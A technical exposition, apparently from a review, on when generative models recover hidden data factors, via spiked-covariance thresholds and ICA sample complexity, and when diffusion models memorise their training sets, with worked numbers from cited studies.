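Autoregressive models, including most language models, generate text through a series of random choices. Even if two of them used the same random numbers, small differences in their probabilities would soon lead them to choose different tokens. If they chose differently 1% of the time, the chance that they would still match after 1,000 tokens would be about 0.00004. After the first mismatch they continue from different texts, so even very similar models could write completely different stories. Their next-token probabilities on a fixed text are easier to compare, but this comparison also misses errors that both models share. Maillard and Goldt describe extending their theory to these models as perhaps the most important open question.

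## Recovering the dominant factors: a sharp threshold

Two linear models can match closely before either has recovered the most important factor in the data. A factor here is a hidden cause that makes many coordinates vary together, as lighting does across portraits. The number of examples needed to find a factor depends on how much variance it adds.

The usual model for studying this is the spiked covariance

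$$\Sigma=I+b\,uu^\top,$$

where $u$ is a vector of length one. The data have variance $1+b$ along $u$ and variance 1 in every perpendicular direction. Data with two clusters have this covariance if half the points scatter around $\sqrt b\,u$ and half around $-\sqrt b\,u$, with variance one in every direction. For $b=4$ and $d=4{,}096$, the centres are 4 apart. Two points from the same cluster are typically 90.5 apart, and two from different clusters 90.6, so distances between points hardly reveal the clusters. But someone who knew $u$ could project a new point onto it and name the right cluster 98% of the time. With $b=0.5$ this falls to 76%.

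### Why there is a threshold

The obvious estimate of $u$ is the leading sample direction, the eigenvector of the sample covariance with the largest eigenvalue. Even without a factor, chance spreads the sample eigenvalues up to an edge at $(1+\sqrt{d/n})^2$. The factor stands out only if it produces an eigenvalue above that edge.

Benaych-Georges and Nadakuditi (2009), in *The eigenvalues and eigenvectors of finite, low rank perturbations*, give a short derivation of when this happens. Rescale the examples so that the variance along $u$ is also one, and let $S$ be their sample covariance, with eigenvalues $s_k$ and eigenvectors $v_k$. Undoing the rescaling puts the factor back. A number $z$ above the edge is then an eigenvalue of the sample covariance exactly when

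$$b\sum_{k=1}^d (u\cdot v_k)^2\,\frac{s_k}{z-s_k}=1.$$

The rescaled data have no preferred direction, so $u$ overlaps about equally with all the eigenvectors and $(u\cdot v_k)^2\approx1/d$. The condition becomes

$$\mathbb E\left[\frac{s}{z-s}\right]=\frac1b,$$

where $s$ follows the Marchenko–Pastur law. The left side is close to zero for large $z$ and rises as $z$ comes down towards the edge. Because few eigenvalues lie very near the edge, the average stays finite there and reaches only $\sqrt{n/d}$. If $1/b$ is larger than this, the equation has no solution and the factor produces no separate eigenvalue. The threshold is therefore

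$$\frac nd=\frac1{b^2}.$$

Above it, the top eigenvalue approaches $(1+b)\left(1+\frac{d}{bn}\right)$, and the leading sample direction $\hat v$ satisfies

$$(\hat v\cdot u)^2\to\frac{1-\dfrac{d}{b^2n}}{1+\dfrac{d}{bn}}.$$

Below the threshold, the squared overlap between the leading sample direction and $u$ goes to zero as $n$ and $d$ grow in proportion, so that direction carries no information about $u$.

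Baik, Ben Arous and Péché (2005), in *Phase transition of the largest eigenvalue for non-null complex sample covariance matrices*, proved the eigenvalue part for complex Gaussian data with at least as many examples as coordinates. Mathematicians call the threshold the BBP transition after them, although Maillard and Goldt trace it to a 1976 physics paper by Edwards and Jones.

A rough argument in *Finite sample approximation results for principal component analysis* (2009) places the threshold where the top eigenvalue is about as large as the noise. This gives the right dependence on $n$ and $d$, but not the constant. With $b=0.5$ and $n=8d$, for example, the variance along $u$ is 1.5, which is below the edge at 1.83. Chance correlations between $u$ and the other directions push the top eigenvalue up to 1.875, just above the edge, so the noise doesn't hide the factor.

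Recovery is still partial above the threshold. *A Guide for Sparse PCA* notes, citing Johnstone and Lu, that the leading sample direction converges to the true one only if $d/n$ goes to zero. Reaching a squared overlap of 0.9 between the two directions takes about $2.9\,d$ examples for $b=4$ and $58\,d$ for $b=0.5$.

### Agreement and recovery come apart

Maillard and Goldt measure recovery by training two models on separate data and computing the factor overlap $Q$, the absolute cosine between the models' leading directions. These directions are unrelated except for their shared component along the true factor $u$, so $Q$ equals the squared overlap of either one with $u$. The table compares $Q$ with the agreement overlap $q$, the average similarity of the two models' outputs from the same noise.

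| Load $n/d$ | Agreement $q$ | Factor overlap $Q$, $b=4$ | Factor overlap $Q$, $b=0.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/16 | 0.06 | 0 | 0 |
| 1/4 | 0.23 | 0.38 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.72 | 0.75 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0 |
| 8 | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.40 |
| 100 | 0.998 | 0.997 | 0.94 |

The strong factor starts to appear at $n=d/16$ (256 examples for 4,096 coordinates), when the models' outputs are still almost unrelated. The weak factor appears only at $n=4d$, although two models already agree at about 0.92 at $n=3d$. At $n=8d$, the two models' leading directions have an overlap of 0.4 with each other and 0.63 with the true direction. Sorting new points into the two clusters by their projection onto one of these directions would be correct about 67% of the time.

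At $n=3d$, the model's variance along $u$ is typically within about 1.3% of the correct value, 1.5, because a single variance is easy to estimate. But the sample eigenvalues range from 0.18 to 2.49, so a variance of 1.5 does not distinguish $u$ from other directions. The model's samples may still serve their purpose, but a scientist who took the main factor from the model would get a direction produced by chance. Maillard and Goldt raise this concern about the growing use of generative models in the natural sciences.

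The KL divergence per coordinate is just as insensitive to the factor. Suppose that a model has every variance right except along $u$, where it has 1 instead of $1+b$. The divergence from truth to model is

$$\tfrac12\big(b-\log(1+b)\big),$$

or 0.05 nats for $b=0.5$ and 1.2 nats for $b=4$. Spread over 4,096 coordinates, even the larger figure is only 0.0003 nats per coordinate, while the ordinary sampling error at $n=3d$ totals about 640 nats. Yet for $b=4$, missing the factor is enough by itself to put the total variation distance at 0.37.

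### The link to the maximum-sliced distance

The maximum-sliced distance depends on the direction in which two distributions differ most, so a single factor can affect it greatly. The idea comes from work on GANs. *Max-Sliced Wasserstein Distance and its use for GANs* (2019) proposed a Wasserstein version, partly because the number of samples needed to estimate it for Gaussians grows only polynomially with the dimension.

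Maillard and Goldt computed their version, half the largest error in variance along any direction, exactly for the spiked covariance:

$$\begin{cases}\sqrt{\dfrac dn}+\dfrac d{2n} & \text{if } b<1+\sqrt{d/n},\\[2ex] \dfrac{(1+b)\,d}{4bn}\left(1+\sqrt{1+\dfrac{4bn}d}\right) & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

In the upper case the largest error lies in directions that look too variable by chance, and the factor plays no part. In the lower case it comes from false correlations between the factor and the other directions. These also tilt the leading sample direction away from $u$, so the distance and the factor overlap improve together. As $Q$ approaches one, the distance is approximately

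$$\tfrac12\sqrt{b(1+b)(1-Q)}.$$

In this sense, factor recovery governs the maximum-sliced distance, but only for strong factors. The lower formula applies once $n$ reaches $d/9$ when $b=4$, and it never applies when $b \le 1$.

By this distance, a model that has partly recovered the factor can still do worse than standard Gaussian noise. The noise is at distance $b/2$ from the truth, which is 0.25 for $b=0.5$, while the model fitted to $n=8d$ examples is at distance 0.42. Fitting a model that beats the noise takes about $20\,d$ examples for $b=0.5$. For $b=4$ it takes about $0.7\,d$, more than ten times the number at which the factor first appears.

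### Factors in images

Photographs have gradually decaying eigenvalues rather than one strong direction on a flat background, which makes the plain factor overlap misleading. Maillard and Goldt fitted linear models to separate sets of CelebA portraits and found that $Q$ was large after a few images and then rose smoothly. ImageNet patches gave the same result.

A steep spectrum produces a high overlap even if the data have no hidden factor. If the coordinates are independent Gaussians with variances $1/k^2$, the leading direction has four times the variance of the next, so sampling noise rarely mixes them up. In any high dimension, the leading directions of two training sets with $n$ examples each have an overlap of about $1-0.9/n$, or 0.98 for 50 examples. In images, the leading directions are broad waves. Ricci, Bardone and Goldt (2025), in *Feature learning from non-Gaussian inputs*, attribute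 this to image patches having nearly the same statistics at every position. Two sets of photographs can therefore have nearly the same leading direction whatever they depict.

To separate the factor from the decay, Maillard and Goldt write the covariance as a power law of amplitudes $\sigma_k$ combined with a spiked correlation matrix $I+b\,uu^\top$. If $\lambda$ is the largest eigenvalue of this covariance, the $k$-th component of its leading eigenvector is proportional to

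$$\frac{\sigma_k u_k}{\lambda-\sigma_k^2}.$$

Coordinates with large amplitudes dominate this vector, so it may be only weakly related to $u$. Dividing each pixel by its standard deviation does not help, because all pixels have similar variances. The power law appears only in the Fourier coefficients, which describe the strength of each wave in an image and the position of its crests.

The corrected measure, the rotated factor overlap $Q^*$, therefore takes the Fourier transform of every image and divides each coefficient by its standard deviation over the data set. It then compares the leading eigenvectors of the two resulting correlation matrices. According to *Asymptotics of ultra-high-dimensional generalized spiked sample covariance matrix* (2026), spiked correlation matrices also have a BBP-type transition.

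In synthetic power-law data with $b=1$, the rotated overlap $Q^*$ rose sharply around $n=d$, as the formula $1/b^2$ predicts. It also rose sharply for CelebA portraits and ImageNet patches. Maillard and Goldt then computed $Q^*$ for two sets of diffusion-model images: those from their own U-Nets and the faces that Kadkhodaie and colleagues had generated. $Q^*$ had a sharp transition in both sets, while the plain overlap was uninformative.

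A control experiment multiplied every Fourier coefficient of every CelebA image by an independent random phase. This shifts each wave by a random amount, which destroys the correlations between waves but keeps the power-law spectrum. On these scrambled images, $Q^*$ stayed near zero at every training set size, while $q$ and $Q$ did not change, so linear models agree as well on them as on the original faces.

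For images, Maillard and Goldt plot the overlaps against $n/w$, where $w$ is the image width in pixels, rather than against $n/d$ as in the spiked model. For an image 64 pixels wide, $n/w=1$ means 64 examples, but $n/d=1$ means 4,096. If the transition stays at the same $n/w$ for all widths, the threshold formula implies that $b$ grows as $\sqrt w$, since $d=w^2$, so the factor would be stronger in larger images.

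$Q^*$ also depends on the choice of basis. In the pixel basis it behaves much like the plain overlap. In the basis of the true covariance eigenvectors, the coordinates are uncorrelated by definition, so no factor remains to recover. The Fourier basis is a natural choice for images because waves are uncorrelated if an image's statistics stay the same when it is shifted and wrapped around at the edges. Correlations between waves can show that position matters, as it does in portraits with the eyes always in the same place. Some correlations may instead come from the edges, since the left and right sides of a real picture do not match up. The phase control removes both kinds of correlation, so it cannot separate them.

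A high $Q^*$ does not rule out copying either. A diffusion model that reproduces its training images also reproduces their correlations, so two such models score as high as their training sets do.

Maillard and Goldt point out a similar problem in social networks. A few people have far more connections than the rest, so the leading eigenvector may separate popular people from unpopular ones and miss the communities. Two models could therefore agree on that eigenvector without having learned the communities.

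### Factors that the covariance cannot show

All these methods rely on the covariance. If we shrink the two-cluster data along $u$ until the variance there is also one, the covariance becomes the identity, and no amount of data reveals the factor through it. The clusters are still just as distinct. For $b=4$, their centres are at $\pm0.89$ and each has a standard deviation of 0.45 along $u$.

A learner has to use higher-order statistics instead. One is the excess kurtosis, which for a projection with mean zero and variance one is the average fourth power minus 3. It is zero for a Gaussian and $-1.28$ along $u$ in this example. Independent component analysis (ICA) is a family of methods that search for the least Gaussian directions.

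In *Large Dimensional Independent Component Analysis*, Auddy and Yuan (2023) studied data made up entirely of independent non-Gaussian factors in unknown directions. They proved that, with unlimited computation, on the order of $d/\varepsilon^2$ examples are necessary and sufficient to find the directions with error $\varepsilon$. Their estimator is impractical because it measures the kurtosis along up to $9^d$ directions, or about $10^{19}$ for only 20 coordinates.

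Faster methods seem to need more data. Auddy and Yuan proved that no algorithm whose output is a low-degree polynomial of the data can find the directions with fewer than about $d^2$ examples, up to logarithmic factors. Many standard algorithms are of this kind, but the theorem does not rule out every fast algorithm. Auddy and Yuan also gave a practical method that succeeds with $d^2$ examples.

Searching for the direction with the highest sample kurtosis also fails when the number of samples $n$ is below $d^2$, even if the search is perfect. A training example has length about $\sqrt d$, so it adds about $d^2/n$ to the average fourth power along its own direction. If $n$ is much smaller than $d^2$, this exceeds the kurtosis of a real factor, and the search can return the direction of a training example instead.

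| Method | Examples needed, order of magnitude | For $d=4{,}096$ | What the result covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any method, unlimited computation | $d$ | $4\times10^3$ | Information in the data |
| Low-degree polynomial algorithms | $d^2$ | $2\times10^7$ | A broad class of algorithms |
| One-neuron diffusion denoiser, one pass over the data | $d^3$ | $7\times10^{10}$ | One training procedure |
| FastICA from a random start | $d^4$ | $3\times10^{14}$ | One algorithm |

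The last row comes from Ricci and colleagues' analysis of FastICA, the most popular ICA algorithm. They also proved that stochastic gradient descent can reach $d^2$ with a smoothed loss, but this requires tuning the loss to the data.

Bardone and colleagues proved the result for the denoiser, whose single neuron responds to one direction $w$. This direction starts out random, so its overlap $\alpha$ with the factor is initially only about $1/\sqrt d$. For a factor that is visible in the covariance, each gradient step increases $\alpha$ by an amount proportional to $\alpha$, so the overlap grows exponentially. For a purely non-Gaussian factor, the increase is proportional to $\alpha^3$, which is tiny at first. The step size must also be below about $1/d^2$, or the randomness of individual examples overwhelms the signal. Escaping the random start then takes about $d$ divided by the step size,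 or $d^3$ steps, each with a new example.

The number of samples needed falls to about $d$, up to logarithmic factors, if the data also contain a covariance factor whose strength is positively correlated with that of the non-Gaussian factor. The covariance then contains some information about the non-Gaussian factor, so the neuron no longer has to learn it from higher-order statistics alone. The neuron's initial overlaps with the two factors must also have the same sign, which happens half the time.

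Real images seem easier to learn than the isolated factor. Bardone and colleagues trained a U-Net on greyscale CIFAR-10 images and tested it on Gaussian data with the same mean and covariance. For about the first 1,000 steps, it denoised both equally well, so it was using only pairwise statistics. After that, it did better on the images. They note that even a requirement of $d^2$ examples would not fully explain such a quick change. Ricci and colleagues found that FastICA recovers a non-Gaussian direction from ImageNet patches with about $d^2$ examples instead of $d^4$, and attribute this to how strongly non-Gaussian images are.

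The test loss may not show whether a model has found a factor of this kind. In *A solvable high-dimensional model where nonlinear autoencoders learn structure invisible to PCA* (2026), a nonlinear network with one neuron recovers the hidden structure, but a linear network that misses it has the lower test loss.

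## When an exact fit to the data memorises it

An unrestricted diffusion model that reaches the exact minimum of its training loss learns the empirical score and memorises its training set. Yang (2022), in *A Mathematical Framework for Learning Probability Distributions*, attributes this problem to the task itself, because a useful model must be able to fit any distribution and only the distribution of the examples is available in training. In regression, by contrast, a function that passes through every training point can still predict well between them.

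### Two points on a line

The denoiser that fits the training set exactly returns a weighted average of the training points. Suppose the training set consists of the two numbers $-1$ and $1$. For a noisy input $y$, the ratio of the two weights is

$$\frac{w_+}{w_-}=\exp\left(\frac{(y+1)^2-(y-1)^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)=e^{2y/\sigma^2},$$

and the denoiser returns $w_+-w_-=\tanh(y/\sigma^2)$. The table shows its output for $y=0.5$ as the noise falls. The last column gives the ideal output, $y/(1+\sigma^2)$, if the true distribution is a standard Gaussian.

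| Noise $\sigma$ | Weight on the point at 1 | Output of the exact fit | Ideal output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.46 | 0.25 |
| 0.5 | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.40 |
| 0.25 | 0.9999999 | 1.00 | 0.47 |

At high noise, two examples are enough to give nearly the right answer. At low noise, the sampler moves towards the nearer example, which further increases that example's weight. With the deterministic sampler, every positive starting value ends at 1 and every negative one at $-1$.

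### Guessing the source

In high dimension, the weights collapse onto one example while the noise is still much larger than the signal. To see when this happens, suppose someone picks a training example at random, adds noise to it, and shows the result $y$ to a player who has the whole training set and must guess which example $y$ came from. By Bayes' rule, the probability the player should give each example is exactly its weight in the denoiser. The weights therefore collapse when the player can easily identify the source.

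Let $x_1$ be the source, and write $p(y\mid x)$ for the density of the noisy input given a clean example $x$. The other $n-1$ examples have nothing to do with $y$, so each contributes $p_\sigma(y)$ on average, the density of noised data at $y$. The odds in favour of the true source are then about

$$\frac{w_1}{1-w_1}\approx\frac1n\cdot\frac{p(y\mid x_1)}{p_\sigma(y)}.$$

The average of $\log\big(p(y\mid x)/p_\sigma(y)\big)$ is the mutual information $I(x;y)$, which measures how much the noisy input reveals about the clean one. In high dimension, this logarithm typically adds up many small contributions and stays close to its average. The logarithm of the odds is therefore about $I(x;y)-\log n$, and the weights collapse when

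$$I(x;y)>\log n .$$

For 100,000 examples, $\log n$ is 11.5 nats, or about 17 yes-or-no answers. A picture of 4,096 independent pixels can supply this much information even if each pixel contributes only 0.0028 nats. For Gaussian pixels with variance one, the information is $\frac d2\log(1+1/\sigma^2)$. Setting this equal to $\log n$ gives the noise variance at which the collapse begins:

$$\sigma_c^2=\frac{1}{n^{2/d}-1}.$$

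With $d=4{,}096$ and $n=100{,}000$, $\sigma_c$ is 13.3. A person would see only static at that noise level, but the exact fit already puts most of its weight on one training picture. Lowering $\sigma_c$ to 1 would take $2^{2048}$ examples, or about $10^{616}$, and lowering it to 0.1 would take about $10^{4105}$. Stopping the sampler just before the collapse doesn't help, because the output would still be mostly noise.

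### Collapse as a phase transition

Biroli, Bonnaire and colleagues (2024), in *Dynamical Regimes of Diffusion Models*, derived this threshold for data with two Gaussian clusters. They measure noise by a time $t$, during which the data shrink by a factor $e^{-t}$ while the noise variance rises to $1-e^{-2t}$. For clusters of variance $v$, the collapse happens at

$$t_C=\frac12\log\left(1+\frac{v}{n^{2/d}-1}\right),$$

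which is the same threshold as above in different units. The time $t_C$ stays moderate only if $\log n$ grows in proportion to $d$, so avoiding the collapse takes a number of examples exponential in the dimension.

The difficult part of the derivation is the sum over the other $n-1$ examples. A few examples close to $y$ can dominate it, and then the sum is no longer near its average. Biroli and colleagues solved this with the random energy model, which physicists use to study glass. The model has very many states with independent random energies. At high temperature the probability is spread over many states, but below a critical temperature nearly all of it lies on the few with the lowest energy. Here the training examples are the states, and examples closer to $y$ have lower energy.

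They also give a simpler argument based on volumes. At low noise, the noised training set fills $n$ separate balls around the examples. The true noised distribution fills a larger region, whose volume is the exponential of the distribution's entropy. The balls grow as the noise rises, and the collapse begins at the noise level where their total volume equals that of the region. Above this threshold, the noised training set and the noised true distribution are the same to leading order in $d$. The argument doesn't require Gaussian data.

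Before the collapse, a sample settles on one of the clusters when the noise variance is about as large as the leading eigenvalue of the covariance. Mirafzali and Marinescu illustrate both events with six training points in two clusters on a line, where each trajectory settles first on a cluster and later on a single point. *Dynamical Regimes of Discrete Diffusion Models* (2026) found the same stages and criteria for discrete data.

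To test the threshold on photographs, Biroli and colleagues trained U-Nets on 2,000 ImageNet pictures, at 16 and 32 pixels wide, and on 200 larger pictures from LSUN, a collection of scenes. They stopped the sampler at various noise levels, made two copies of the half-finished picture, and let each continue with its own fresh noise. Below a certain noise level, both copies usually ended on the same training picture. That level agreed well with the one predicted by the entropy calculation. The training sets had to be small because with more examples the networks could not represent the sharp changes in the empirical score at low noise, so the experiment confirms the threshold only for networks that fit the empirical score.

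A smoother score than the exact one avoids the collapse, but Biroli and colleagues point out that smoothing at high noise, where the sample's cluster is determined, can change how often each cluster comes up. The model might then produce realistic pictures of pandas and seashores in the wrong proportions.

### Data on a surface

If the data have only $d'$ degrees of freedom, the noisy input can reveal much less about them. Achilli, Ambrogioni and colleagues (2025), in *Memorization and Generalization in Generative Diffusion under the Manifold Hypothesis*, calculated the collapse for data on a random $d'$-dimensional surface in $d$ dimensions. If the surface is flat and the average variance per coordinate is one, each of its $d'$ directions has variance $d/d'$, and the threshold becomes

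$$\sigma_c^2=\frac{d/d'}{n^{2/d'}-1}.$$

An analysis of curved surfaces using a method from statistical physics showed similar behaviour, but the number of examples needed was exponential in the intrinsic dimension instead of the ambient one.

This is a large improvement, but probably not enough for photographs. With $d=4{,}096$, 100,000 examples and $d'=19$, the lower of the published estimates for ImageNet, $\sigma_c$ falls only from 13.3 to 9.6. Lowering it to 0.1 would take about $10^{41}$ examples. Achilli and colleagues also consider a weaker requirement, that the sampler come close to the surface before it collapses. If the denoiser may still remove a fraction $\epsilon$ of the variation along the surface at that point, this takes about $\epsilon^{-d'/2}$ examples, or $10^{19}$ for $\epsilon=0.01$ and $d'=19$.

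They also calculated the noise level at which the noised training set is closest to the clean true distribution in KL divergence. In every case they calculated, it was below the collapse threshold. Lowering the noise reduces the blur, and for a while this improves the fit more than the gaps between examples worsen it. Each draw from the noised training set is a training example plus noise, and below the threshold one can tell which example it came from. The noised training set that is best by this measure therefore consists of recognisable noisy copies.

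### Local denoisers

The game also becomes harder if the player sees only part of the noisy picture. Hunt, Kamb and Ganguli (2026), in *An exact information theory of generalization phase transitions in Bayesian diffusion models*, built a family of denoisers on this idea. In its simplest version, the output at pixel $j$ depends only on a square patch $\Omega$ of the noisy picture around that pixel:

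$$\hat f_j(y)=\sum_{i=1}^n w_i(y_\Omega)\,x_{i,j},\qquad w_i(y_\Omega)\propto\exp\left(-\frac{\|y_\Omega-x_{i,\Omega}\|^2}{2\sigma^2}\right).$$

This is the exact fit, but it compares patches instead of whole pictures. The training picture with the most weight can differ from pixel to pixel, so the result can combine an eye from one face with a chin from another.

Hunt and colleagues call a pixel's weights memorising when they lie on a single training picture. To measure how widely the weights spread, they use the entropy $S=-\sum_iw_i\log w_i$. It is zero if one picture has all the weight and $\log n$ if all pictures have the same weight. Their main theorem gives its average over noisy inputs:

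$$S=\max\big(\log n-I(x;y_\Omega),\,0\big).$$

The patch carries some amount of information $I$, in nats, about the clean picture. The weights therefore spread over about $n/e^{I}$ pictures if $I < \log n$, and otherwise collapse onto one or a few.

Half of this result follows from Fano's inequality, which implies that nobody can reliably identify one of $n$ equally likely sources from less than $\log n$ nats. The inequality does not show that the weights collapse as soon as the information exceeds $\log n$. The full proof uses the random energy model and sorts the training pictures by how well they explain the noisy patch. Pictures that explain it well are rare but get large weights. The sum of the weights depends mainly on the level of fit where the number of pictures times the weight of each is largest. If a training set of size $n$ contains many pictures at that level, the logarithm of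 their number is $\log n-I$. If it contains none, the weight falls on the few pictures that fit best.

The theorem holds for almost any distribution of pictures, but it has several conditions:

- The examples are independent draws from the true distribution.
- Very good and very bad fits become rare fast enough, and smoothly enough, for the counting argument to work.
- The information in individual noisy patches stays close to its average. For noised training pictures, the log-ratio of densities for the source must do so too.
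- $\log n$ is large. The correction, relative to $\log n$, is of the order of $\log\log n/\log n$.

For 100,000 examples, the last ratio is still 0.21, so in practice the weights collapse gradually rather than at a sharp threshold. Hunt and colleagues also proved a version for a single noisy patch, which replaces the average information with the amount that patch provides. The weights can therefore collapse for an unusual patch at a noise level where they do not for ordinary ones.

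For whole pictures, the theorem proves the entropy criterion that Biroli and colleagues had conjectured for general data. It doesn't apply to every denoiser; a linear denoiser uses the whole noisy picture, which often carries far more than $\log n$ nats of information, yet never collapses onto one example. Hunt and colleagues acknowledge that their theory cannot describe a preference for linear functions or other effects of architecture and training.

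### The critical patch size

At each noise level there is a critical patch width $L_c$, at which the information equals $\log n$. For independent Gaussian pixels with variance one,

$$L_c=\sqrt{\frac{2\log n}{\log(1+1/\sigma^2)}},$$

which is close to $\sigma\sqrt{2\log n}$ at high noise. The table gives the width in pixels.

| Noise $\sigma$ | $L_c$ with 100,000 examples | $L_c$ with 10 million examples |
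|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.2 | 2.6 |
| 1 | 5.8 | 6.8 |
| 3 | 14.8 | 17.5 |
| 10 | 48 | 57 |

The critical width falls as generation proceeds. A local model can use most of a 64-pixel picture at the start, when it sets the broad layout, but only a few neighbouring pixels at the end, when it fills in detail. A hundred times more data widens the patch by only 18%.

Neighbouring pixels in photographs are correlated, so they repeat much of the same information and the patch can be wider. Among all distributions with a given covariance, a Gaussian makes the noisy patch most informative. If the patch has covariance eigenvalues $\lambda_k$, then

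$$I(x;y_\Omega)\le\frac12\sum_k\log\left(1+\frac{\lambda_k}{\sigma^2}\right).$$

The patch width at which this bound reaches $\log n$ is therefore a safe lower estimate of the true critical width.

Hunt and colleagues argue that the best patch width for denoising new pictures is close to the critical width. A narrower patch leaves out useful information, while a wider one makes the denoiser search for the nearest training picture. In one example at $\sigma=1$, a patch 5 pixels wide did poorly on both a training picture and a new one. A 7-pixel patch gave the best result on the new picture. With 15 pixels, the denoiser restored the training picture perfectly but failed on the new one.

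### Tests on pictures and networks

To test the theorem, Hunt and colleagues took 5-by-5 patches from colour pictures 32 pixels wide and used training sets of 256 to 16,384 pictures. They lowered the noise step by step and computed $\log n-S$, which measures how much the patch had narrowed down the source. According to the theorem, this should follow the mutual information and then level off at $\log n$. It did for two kinds of synthetic data, for which they could calculate the mutual information.

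The test is weaker for real images from CIFAR-10 and CelebA, because nobody can calculate their mutual information exactly and the comparison uses the Gaussian upper bound instead. The measured values followed the bound closely or stayed below it, and levelled off at $\log n$ as predicted. This supports the plateau and the approximate position of the threshold, but an upper bound cannot confirm the exact position.

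These tests concern the theoretical denoiser, which involves no neural network. To compare the local model with networks, Hunt and colleagues trained diffusion transformers and U-Nets with attention layers on CelebA, CIFAR-10, MNIST and FashionMNIST (small pictures of clothes). They gave both the same starting noise and compared the resulting pictures pixel by pixel. The median $r^2$, the share of pixel variation that the local model accounts for, reached about 0.85 to 0.93. Local models and networks trained on separate halves of the data all produced similar pictures.

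The agreement peaked after 10 to 30 passes through the training data and then slowly declined, so the local theory describes an early stage of training for these architectures. Kamb and Ganguli had earlier found an $r^2$ of about 0.9 even for fully trained networks, but those were small and purely convolutional, so each output pixel could depend only on a limited neighbourhood. The decline in larger networks could come from learning longer-range dependence, from copying, or from both, and $r^2$ alone is not enough to tell which.

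Even the peak $r^2$ of 0.9 allows large errors in fine detail, because most pixel variation in photographs comes from a few broad patterns. A linear model also produces faces similar to those of trained networks. The match is evidence that early networks behave much like local denoisers, but it does not prove that they avoid memorisation for the same reason.

### How the number of examples grows with image width

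A local model works well only if the critical patch is wide enough to contain the pixels that matter for denoising. How wide is that? The power spectrum of an image gives the average strength of waves at each spatial frequency $\nu$. In photographs it falls roughly as $A\nu^{-\alpha}$, with $\alpha$ close to 2. Noise has equal power at all frequencies, so it hides every wave with $A\nu^{-\alpha}<\sigma^2$. The shortest wave that remains visible has a length of about

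$$L_{\mathrm{spec}}=\left(\frac{\sigma^2}{A}\right)^{1/\alpha}.$$

The best linear denoiser averages over a neighbourhood of about this width, so a local denoiser needs a patch at least as wide.

If $\alpha=2$, each doubling of frequency adds the same amount of variance, and the image is scale-invariant. The width the denoiser needs then grows in proportion to $\sigma$, and at high noise the critical width grows at least as fast. A training set large enough for small images is therefore large enough for images of any width.

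For $\alpha=2-\epsilon$, the needed width grows as $\sigma^{2/(2-\epsilon)}$, slightly faster than the critical width, which is of the order of $\sigma\sqrt{\log n}$. The training set must grow to make up the difference. Requiring $\sigma\sqrt{\log n}$ to be at least of the order of $L_{\mathrm{spec}}$, and using $\sigma^2\propto L_{\mathrm{spec}}^{2-\epsilon}$, gives

$$\log n\ \gtrsim\ \frac{L_{\mathrm{spec}}^2}{\sigma^2}\ \propto\ L_{\mathrm{spec}}^{\epsilon}.$$

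The largest width that can matter is that of the whole image, $w$, so $\log n$ has to grow as $w^\epsilon$.

Hunt and colleagues are inconsistent about the sign in front of $\epsilon$. They give the spectrum as $\nu^{-2-\epsilon}$ in their introduction but as $\nu^{-(2-\epsilon)}$ in their main text, and only the second leads to their result. If the spectrum were steeper than $\nu^{-2}$, the needed width would grow more slowly than the critical width and wider images would require no extra data, as their appendix confirms. For natural images they give an exponent slightly below 2, with $\epsilon$ between 0.1 and 0.3.

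The amount of data required depends on constants that the argument doesn't specify. Suppose 10,000 examples are just enough for images 32 pixels wide. The table compares how this requirement scales with that of the unrestricted exact fit, which grows exponentially with the number of pixels.

| Image width | $\epsilon=0.1$ | $\epsilon=0.3$ | $\log n$ proportional to pixel count |
|---|---|---|---|
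| 32 | 10,000 | 10,000 | $10^4$ |
| 128 | 39,000 | 1.2 million | $10^{64}$ |
| 1,024 | 450,000 | $2\times10^{11}$ | $10^{4096}$ |

The growth is mild for $\epsilon=0.1$, but for $\epsilon=0.3$, which Hunt and colleagues consider realistic, learning large images would require hundreds of billions of examples. They saw little sign of this growth in their measurements, where the critical and needed widths stayed close at all noise levels. But those images were only about 32 pixels wide, which is too small for a slow divergence to show.

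### Avoiding the collapse is not enough

When the information is just below the threshold of $\log n$, the weights no longer depend on a single training picture, but they may still depend on very few. They spread over about $n/e^{I}$ pictures, so if the information is 2.3 nats below $\log n$, each output pixel is an average over about ten. Another training set would supply a different ten. The variance of an average is inversely proportional to the number of pictures in it, so reducing the variance tenfold at the same patch width takes ten times as much data.

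More data cannot remove the local denoiser's bias. Even with unlimited examples, it returns the average clean value given the patch, whereas the ideal denoiser uses the whole picture. Suppose an image has two Gaussian pixels with variance one and a correlation of 0.9, and the local model's patch is a single pixel. With 100,000 examples, the model avoids collapse down to a noise level of about 0.00001, and two such models trained on separate data would agree almost perfectly. But both would generate the two pixels independently, so their KL divergence from the true distribution would stay at about 0.83 nats however many examples they had.

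Wide patches at high noise let a local model coordinate the broad layout of a picture. The patches are small by the time it generates fine detail, so it cannot match the patterns on two earrings that are far apart. Hunt and colleagues proved that, for Gaussian images with a power-law spectrum, patches that grow in proportion to $L_{\mathrm{spec}}$ reproduce the spectrum's exponent, though its overall strength can still be wrong. They also cite evidence that choosing patches this way fails on MNIST, which they describe as highly non-Gaussian. Pairwise correlations can miss long-range dependence in such data, so a patch chosen from the spectrum can be too small.

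## How model size and training time move the threshold

A deep network starts training with random weights and gradually approaches the exact fit that copies the training set. Whether it copies therefore depends on how long it trains and whether it is large enough to represent that fit. This means the number of examples at which copying stops depends on the network and its training as well as on the data.

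### Two time scales

Bonnaire, Urfin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Diffusion Models Don't Memorize*, trained U-Nets on 128 to 32,768 greyscale CelebA faces, each 32 by 32 pixels. At many points during training, they generated 10,000 pictures and measured their quality with FID. They counted a picture as a copy if it was more than three times closer to one training image than to any other.

A network with 4 million parameters produced its best-quality pictures after about 100,000 training steps, whatever the size of the training set. Copies appeared after about 300 steps per training image, which is 307,000 steps for 1,024 images and 9.8 million for 32,768. With more than about 330 images, the network therefore produces good, new pictures for a period that grows linearly with the number of training images, $n$.

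Bonnaire and colleagues also varied the network's width, the number of channels in its first layers. Both times were inversely proportional to the width. The table applies these rules to the three widths they tried.

| Width | Parameters | Steps until good pictures | Steps until copying, 1,024 images | Images needed to avoid copying for 1 million steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1 million | 188,000 | 614,000 | 1,700 |
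| 32 | 4 million | 94,000 | 307,000 | 3,300 |
| 64 | 16 million | 47,000 | 154,000 | 6,700 |

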